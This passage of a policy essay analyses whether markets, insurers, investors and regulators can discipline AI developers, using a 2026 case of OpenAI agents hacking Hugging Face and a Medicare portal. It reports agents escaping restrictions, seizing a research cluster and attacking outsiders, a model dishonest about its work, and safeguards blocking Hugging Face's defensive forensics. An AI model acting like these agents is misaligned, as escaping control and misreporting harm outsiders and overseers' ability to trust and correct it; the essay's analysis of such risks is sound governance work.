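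OpenAI then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and officials took another week to tell the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why it had not noticed the break-in on its own.

The Medicare breach did little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". That may be why nobody hurried to disclose it. But nobody outside OpenAI knew about the breach, either. When OpenAI admitted its connection to the Hugging Face attack, one day after finding it, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement.

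The delay mattered to customers as well as to Australia. OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A company choosing a model that week could read OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, but could not have known about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented three weeks before. The breach involved an internal agent without the usual safeguards, so customers can learn little from it about how Astra would behave for them, but more about how quickly OpenAI would tell them if something went wrong.

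OpenAI also left the breach out on 16 September, when it published its new framework for reporting such incidents along with six examples. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". This has a good security reason, because early publication could help criminals attack a website before its owner has fixed it. But it means customers and insurers may hear last about incidents that harm outsiders.

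### Customers had lost nothing

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. The agents had also been running without the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products. A bank that used OpenAI's models to write software therefore had no loss to claim and no clear evidence that its own risk had changed. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and hire forensic specialists, and its users had to replace their tokens, but these were externalities for OpenAI and its customers.

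Forlini mentions no customer that left OpenAI over the attack. This is weak evidence that none did, because companies seldom announce cancelled software contracts and OpenAI, as a private company, did not have to publish quarterly accounts.

One company, Hugging Face, did change models during the incident, but because the first ones were too restrictive. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the models could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and advised other companies to have such a model ready. It said this was not an argument against safeguards, and it did not name the providers. But in this case a developer lost some business because of its caution. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face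 to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models' cyber abilities.

### Two figures for OpenAI's revenue

Reports of OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026 disagree. In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year (relayed by The Paypers, 2026). But Axios had reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that the figure was already close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*).

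Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so the two reports imply about $4.2 billion and $5.8 billion a month. Someone may have mistaken the forecast for the current figure, or the sources may have counted different things. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters, and neither number comes from published accounts. OpenAI told investors that growth had sped up after it released Astra, so neither report contains any sign that sales fell.

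Investors do not seem to have been put off either. OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers, compared with $852 billion in March, according to Reuters. No one had paid the higher valuation, but a company in serious trouble with investors would be unlikely to ask for it.

### What growth can and can't show

To measure how customers reacted, we would need to know what OpenAI would have earned without the attack:

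effect of the attack = actual revenue − revenue without the attack

Suppose OpenAI's revenue would have reached $55 billion a year by October if its agents had never attacked anyone. Then actual revenue of $50 billion would mean the attack cost it $5 billion a year, even though sales kept rising. If revenue would have reached $50 billion anyway, the attack cost it nothing.

Economists often estimate the missing number from a similar company that had no such incident, but there is no good match here. Anthropic comes closest, though its agents had also attacked outside companies during tests, as had Meta's.

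Two other changes at the same time could have hidden the loss of some worried customers. Astra was better than the models it replaced, and OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and said the cuts had increased usage.

Customers who cared might also have stayed because leaving was expensive. Suppose that after the attack, an accountancy firm using OpenAI's models raised its estimate of its expected losses by $10,000 a year. If testing another model, rewriting its instructions and retraining its staff would cost $30,000, the firm would need at least three years to recover that cost, and it would have no proof that the other developer was more careful. It might sensibly stay and limit its risk by stopping its AI agent from sending emails. A firm with a yearly contract might have to wait until 2027 to leave, so some customers may still do so.

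None of this shows that customers did care. They had lost nothing and could not easily tell whether a competitor was safer, so most of them may well have done nothing.

### Insurers were already changing their policies

Reuters reported in August that cyber insurers were adapting their policies as AI agents went rogue. Many of the changes came before the attack on Hugging Face. Filings for AI exclusions had peaked in February, and CFC had added its AI cover in June. The attack may have sped up work that insurers had already begun. Because most policies last a year, many clients would not see any new wording until 2027.

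Cyber insurers are familiar with the kind of losses Hugging Face suffered. A claim against the agent's developer would be harder, because the insurer would have to decide whether its policy covers damage from an attack that nobody told the agent to make.

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI did change its behaviour. It locked away the research model and tightened its controls, which it said would slow its research. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

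In late September OpenAI went further and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It attributed the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. It also came within about a day of the news about Medicare, so the timing fits a safety decision and a reaction to bad publicity equally well.

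Lost sales are a poor explanation for OpenAI's response. It began to act in July, before it could have known how many customers would leave, and most of the changes concerned its research systems, which customers never see. The pauses also cost less than one might assume, because OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during the two weeks in August. At $50 billion a year, it earns about $1.9 billion in two weeks.

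Reputation and the threat of regulation fit the evidence better. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, published its findings and briefed its safety committee, all steps a company takes to reassure officials and the public. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman about the Medicare breach and said Altman had accepted that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch".

But OpenAI also had its own reasons to strengthen its safeguards. After leaving Hugging Face, the agents took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which any company would want to stop, whatever its customers or regulators thought. OpenAI said that Astra's abilities were a separate reason for stronger safeguards. Reputation is also hard to separate from sales, because a company that hopes to sell shares by early 2027 has to worry about what future customers and investors will think, even if the current ones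 stay.

Governments could also threaten OpenAI with criminal charges, while an angry customer could only cancel its subscription. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the Australian inquiry would consider criminal charges over a breach that exposed some statistics and file names.

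## Where market discipline works and where it fails

OpenAI's customers lost nothing when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so they had little reason to react. Other parties have reason to react but lack the information or power to do so.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can infer | What it stands to lose | How it can react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business customer | System card, price, contract | Whether a new model seems better than the old one | Damage to its own work above the developer's liability cap | Switch, or limit what the agent can reach |
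| Large customer | The same, plus its own tests | How often the model fails at common tasks | Damage to its own work | Negotiate, or take away a large contract |
| Insurer | Clients' answers, past claims, tests of a client's system | The error rate of a narrow system | Claims up to the policy limit | Exclude AI, cap the cover, charge more |
| Outside tester | Behaviour in tests, sometimes internal records | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Access and reputation | Publish what the developer's terms allow |
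| State official | Confidential reports on incidents and internal risks | Which companies report problems | Public trust | Sue, or seek a penalty |
| Shareholder | Prospectus, accounts, news | How ordinary business risks affect profits | At most the price of the shares | Sell, or sue |
| Director | Whatever staff show them or they ask for | Whether a new model behaves worse than the last | Reputation, and in rare cases damages | Stop a release, dismiss the chief executive |
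| Outsider | Usually nothing until the harm happens | Very little | Possibly everything | Sue afterwards |

Large customers come closest to meeting all the conditions for market discipline. Deloitte, for example, could test Claude Opus 5.5 on its own code reviews, and it is big enough that a developer would notice if it left. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was dishonest about what work it had done, a fault that paying customers would have hated.

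Outsiders can lose the most and see the least. Publishing more would help them only a little, because they have no subscription to cancel.

### Accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt others

Trout separates product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt everyone else. He also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million, and gives an AI example of each.

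| | Hurts customers | Hurts outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | Someone follows bad advice from a chatbot | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work |
| **Rare and very large** | A coding agent puts a bug in a company's core system, causing widespread shutdowns | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

He published the example of the escaping model about seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

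Customers can discipline the developer of an unsafe product by paying less for it. If they know that a model's mistakes will cost them an average of $30 a year, they will pay $30 less for it. The developer would then gain by spending $20 per customer to prevent the mistakes, even if no court made it pay damages. Trout cites the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell, who argue that this pressure can partly or entirely replace liability. This pressure weakens when customers can't tell how safe a product is, the same problem buyers face in Akerlof's market for used cars. Better disclosure can help with that.

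Competition can even produce too much of this kind of safety. In some models Trout reviews, companies with very similar products spend more on safety than it is worth to society, because each hopes to take customers from the others. He likewise expects AI developers to work hard to reduce false answers, because a company that solved the problem would win a lot of business.

If the $30 of harm falls on strangers, customers will pay the same price whether or not the developer prevents it. Telling customers about the harm won't change what they pay unless they care about the strangers or worry about their own reputation. Some do, but a company that switched models to protect strangers would be paying for a benefit it didn't receive.

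In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law pursues only the criminals, the police must handle 10,000 cases and the developer has little or no obligation to prevent the next 10,000. Ball opposes a central AI regulator and doubts that lawsuits are the right tool, but he thinks any sound system has to make developers bear a meaningful part of the harm to outsiders.

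### When the harm is larger than the company

Making developers pay works only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm to outsiders. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year. The owners of the company can't lose more than the company is worth, so even if courts hold it fully liable,

company's expected loss = chance of disaster × the smaller of the harm and the company's value

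For a company worth $50 billion, that is only $50 million a year. Suppose a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of disaster.

| | Society | Company worth $50 billion | Company worth $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss with it | $500 million | $25 million | $500 million |
| Saving | $500 million | $25 million | $500 million |
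| Saving minus the $200 million cost | +$300 million | −$175 million | +$300 million |

The precaution pays for itself only for a company worth at least $400 billion, so the smaller company would turn it down even if it knew the exact odds.

A company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly what investors thought Anthropic was worth in October 2026, has enough at stake to justify a $200 million precaution, but only if courts make it pay for enough of the harm. If victims could prove only a tenth of their losses, the precaution would save the company $50 million in damages, and the company would have no financial reason to take it. It would break even if it expected to pay for 40% of the harm.

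Companies may take more care than this arithmetic suggests. A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its current assets, though a $50 billion market valuation should already include those profits. The economist Beard pointed out that precautions are partly paid for with the victims' money, because a bankrupt company would have had to hand that money over to them anyway. With a 0.05% chance of bankruptcy, this reduces the $200 million cost of precautions by only $100,000.

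A struggling company may take even less care. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which companies more likely to fail from poor profits than from lawsuits cut safety below the level expected from limited assets alone. He also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies took less care when they couldn't pay for the harm, and says compulsory insurance can help.

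Trout concluded, to his surprise, that developers' inability to pay isn't the main problem in frontier AI. He found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion bill, while several start-ups probably couldn't. His valuations date from 2025, and Anthropic is now worth far more than the $60 billion he used. He chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company, not because it is the most harm that AI could do. A developer that could easily pay $20 billion might be able to pay only a small part of $1 trillion.

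### When slowing down alone costs customers

A developer that could pay in full for the harm it causes might still not slow down, because its competitors would take its customers. Suppose two developers are each worth $1 trillion, and each adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would close the industry. If one of them pauses to improve its safeguards, it halves the risk it adds, which saves each company 0.25% of $1 trillion, or $2.5 billion. The pause costs it $3 billion in delayed sales. If only one company pauses, it also loses $10 billion in business to the other.

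| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | $0 | $0 |
| Both pause | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Only A pauses | −$10.5 billion | +$12.5 billion |
| Only B pauses | +$12.5 billion | −$10.5 billion |

Both would be better off if they both paused, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. They could know every number in the table and still not pause. To pause, they would need an agreement they could enforce or a rule that applied to both.

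OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 seems to have cost it much less than this. But a six-month pause could cost much more in an industry where Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5 after two months. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it won't slow down alone.

Trout thinks the race has led developers to neglect rare disasters in particular, since preventing them wins few customers. As evidence, he cites news reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also points to a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question included work on biased decisions as an example of safety research, about as many experts wanted a higher priority, but fewer said "much" higher. Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophes is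 the most neglected. He may be right, but the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

### Losses that no market can price

Some disasters would destroy the insurers and investors who are supposed to price them. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. A single $1 trillion claim would use up about nine tenths of it, and the insurers would still have to pay for that year's fires and hurricanes, so they probably couldn't honor cover that large.

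Human extinction is the extreme case. Suppose a share in a careful developer will be worth $100 next year and a share in a careless one will be worth $110, unless one of the developers causes human extinction. In that case both shares will be worthless, along with everything else an investor owns. Her own purchase barely affects the odds of extinction, so if the two shares cost the same, she makes more money by buying the careless developer's share. She also can't profit by betting on extinction, because she wouldn't be alive to collect.

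Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against extinction, but he argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the larger risk, to the extent that the two have similar causes. Better controls on escaping agents, for example, could help with both. He has also proposed that governments charge developers premiums for disasters too large to insure, although someone would still have to estimate the risk to set those premiums. Like a pollution tax, the premiums would give developers a reason to be careful, even though the government could never pay out for an extinction.

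### What bank investors noticed before and after 2008

Banking offers a better test of market discipline than AI does, because bank investors can consult published accounts, credit ratings and the prices of debt that trades every day. Economists have studied whether investors notice a bank's risk and whether its managers respond.

Investors can notice risk when they expect to lose money from it. Flannery and Sorescu (1996) examined the subordinated debt of American banks between 1983 and 1991. Holders of this debt are among the last to be repaid when a bank fails, so they should care how risky the bank is. In the early years, when investors had good reason to expect the government to rescue large banks, the interest banks paid on this debt had little to do with their risk. As the government became less willing to protect these investors, riskier banks had to pay higher interest.

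It is much less clear that managers respond to investors. Bliss and Flannery (2002) looked at what American bank managers did after their banks' share and bond prices moved. They found some changes that investors would have wanted, but no strong evidence that investors were influencing managers.

Prices were also a poor warning of the 2008 crisis. The Turner Review, which the UK's financial regulator published in 2009, noted that the cost of insuring big banks' debt against default had fallen for years and reached a record low in early summer 2007. Crockett had warned about this pattern in 2001.

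Acharya, Anginer and Warburton studied the bond prices of American financial companies from 1990 to 2012. Riskier companies paid more to borrow if they were small or medium-sized, but not if they were among the largest. The researchers attributed this difference to investors' belief that the government would rescue the largest companies. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu later found that investors became much less confident of a rescue after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and charged the biggest American banks more to borrow.

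Even people who expect to lose money if a bank fails can react too late to make it more careful. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's accounts showed about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity. Most of its deposits were above the government insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day the following March, and the bank failed.

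Investors in AI developers are in a weaker position. They have no standard measure of a model's risk, and when a model harms outsiders, the developer's lenders lose money only if the developer then struggles to repay its debts. Trout also warns that governments can't credibly promise not to rescue a critical industry. If banks and hospitals come to depend on a few models, lenders may assume that the government would rescue the companies that make them.

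### Ball's certificates in exchange for legal protection

Several writers accept that markets need help but don't want to leave all of it to a government agency. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend voluntary standards that companies and other interested parties develop together. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where practical limits rule out ideal governance.

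Ball proposes a stronger incentive, which is protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a developer's models. Developers could choose whether to join, and would get the protection if a private body certified that they met a heightened standard of care. The government would authorise several of these bodies, which would compete on things like cost and technical methods. They would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, because developers update their models almost weekly.

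Ball gives several reasons to doubt a central regulator. It would know less than the companies it regulated and would tend to defer to them. Doctors, lawyers and media companies could lobby it to slow down AI products that competed with their work. Congress might underfund it, as he says it has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Developers might be more willing to share sensitive information with a neutral private body. He concedes that the British and American governments managed to hire capable people for their AI safety institutes.

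The $1 trillion example shows that Ball's offer appeals most to companies that could already pay for much of the harm they might cause. Suppose all the harm would come from customers' misuse. Outside the scheme, the company worth $1.5 trillion would spend $200 million a year on the precaution and still face $500 million a year in expected damages, for a total of $700 million. It would gain by joining as long as the certifier's requirements cost less than that. The company worth $50 billion expects to lose only $50 million a year outside the scheme, so it wouldn't spend $200 million a year to join.

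Once a developer has joined, the certifier also has to replace the pressure that lawsuits provided. If the certifier didn't require the $200 million precaution, even the larger company would lose its financial reason to take it. Ball says his plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, the government would review the private certifiers' licences periodically but place few restrictions on how they worked.

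An article in The Dispatch objects that this kind of private governance depends on lawsuits remaining unpleasant for developers, who would otherwise have no reason to join, and that this would give lawmakers a reason not to improve liability law. The article also warns that governments would lose touch with the technology if they left the details to others. Ball presents his plan as temporary, for the transition to advanced AI, but a government whose expertise had declined might struggle to take over later.

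California's SB 813 shares some features with Ball's plan, and both are voluntary. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, and a California State Assembly analysis names Fathom as the bill's sponsor. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. Ball's plan offers protection from lawsuits as a reward, but *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the senator's office, doesn't include this protection in its list of the law's main features.

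### Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring each developer to hire a private regulator licensed by the government. Developers could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. The government would set the required results, license regulators that could achieve them, and revoke the licence of any that failed.

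They think this solves two problems. Governments struggle to write technical rules that keep up with AI, and industry standards let companies make value choices that belong to the public. Private regulators would have a financial reason to invent better tests, while the government would keep control of the goals. Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators.

The proposal's main example is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would decide which testers could provide "high confidence" that a model wasn't vulnerable to this misuse, and would make the requirement more specific as it learned more.

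The plan deals with two of the problems above. A developer worth $50 billion could not opt out, and no developer would lose customers by being the only one to accept a regulator. But the government would have trouble judging the regulators' results. It could compare self-driving car accident rates under different regulators, whereas a good regulator and a bad one might both go ten years without an attack using biological weapons.

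The government could use test results instead. China does something similar for chatbots. Under a technical standard that Hadfield and Clark describe, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Such a rule is easy to check, but nobody can convert a 95% refusal rate into the chance of an attack.

Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three companies may be too few to support several competing regulators, which is a serious problem for frontier AI. Regulators that need to win clients might help them cheat, as the polluters' auditors did in Gujarat. The credit rating agencies failed before the 2008 crisis, when they had legal protection for their mistakes and no formal government oversight. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing properly.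 Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but it would still need money and technical experts to do it well.

### What governments could learn from insurers

Ball is right that governments also lack information. California's attorney general has subpoena power but says OpenAI still withheld details of incidents. But unlike customers and investors, governments can order companies to produce information, and they can act to protect outsiders without losing money themselves.

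Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest a cheap way for the American government to learn more about AI catastrophes. Under its terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack every year and asks insurers to estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider. Insurers have to take part unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of policy, and at least 90% of them respond. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

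Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. They argue that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether or not AI was involved. Critics might reply that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which would make them much harder to model than a single attack. Carpenter and colleagues answer that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in 2001, and that nobody will know what is possible until insurers try.

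Having insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical attacks would mainly improve estimates of severity, because they can do this without estimating how likely an attack is. Better severity estimates would still help a government decide which developers could pay for the harm they might cause. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants caused total losses of more than $240 billion. If an AI disaster cost that much, a developer worth $50 billion could pay for only about a fifth of it.

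Copying the rest of the terrorism programme would be riskier. Carpenter and colleagues say the programme makes insurers pay enough of the losses themselves to price the risk properly. Trout disagrees, because the programme charges a flat rate after an attack, whatever risks an insurer took. He cites evidence that this has made insurers less careful than those in comparable countries. The government could run the yearly exercise for AI without promising to pay for the losses.

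### Approval before release

A government could also require developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies do before selling a drug. Carpenter and colleagues don't argue for this in their proposal, though Carpenter has studied whether the American drug approval system could work for AI. They report that Claude Mythos Preview led even some people who usually oppose regulation to consider it.

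Requiring a regulator's approval before a model is sold would avoid several failures of market discipline. Approval comes before the harm, so it doesn't depend on whether the developer could pay afterwards. It would apply to every developer in the country, so none would lose customers there by being the only one to wait. The regulator could turn down a model that had shown a dangerous ability in tests without estimating the yearly probability of harm. Developers would have to show that their models were safe, which would give them a strong reason to gather evidence they might otherwise never collect.

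The regulator would still have trouble deciding when to approve a model, because passing tests can't rule out a rare failure. If the regulator insisted on near certainty, it might never approve anything. If it accepted the developer's own tests, customers might trust the approval more than they should. If requiring approval halved the 0.1% annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it would save society $500 million a year on average. It would be worthwhile only if the delays and lost benefits cost less than that.

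The frequent updates Ball mentions are another difficulty. A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer might change its model the following week, and the regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new review.

Approval before release would also not cover what developers do internally, so it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. To prevent an attack like that, a regulator would need the power to inspect how developers train, test and use their models internally.
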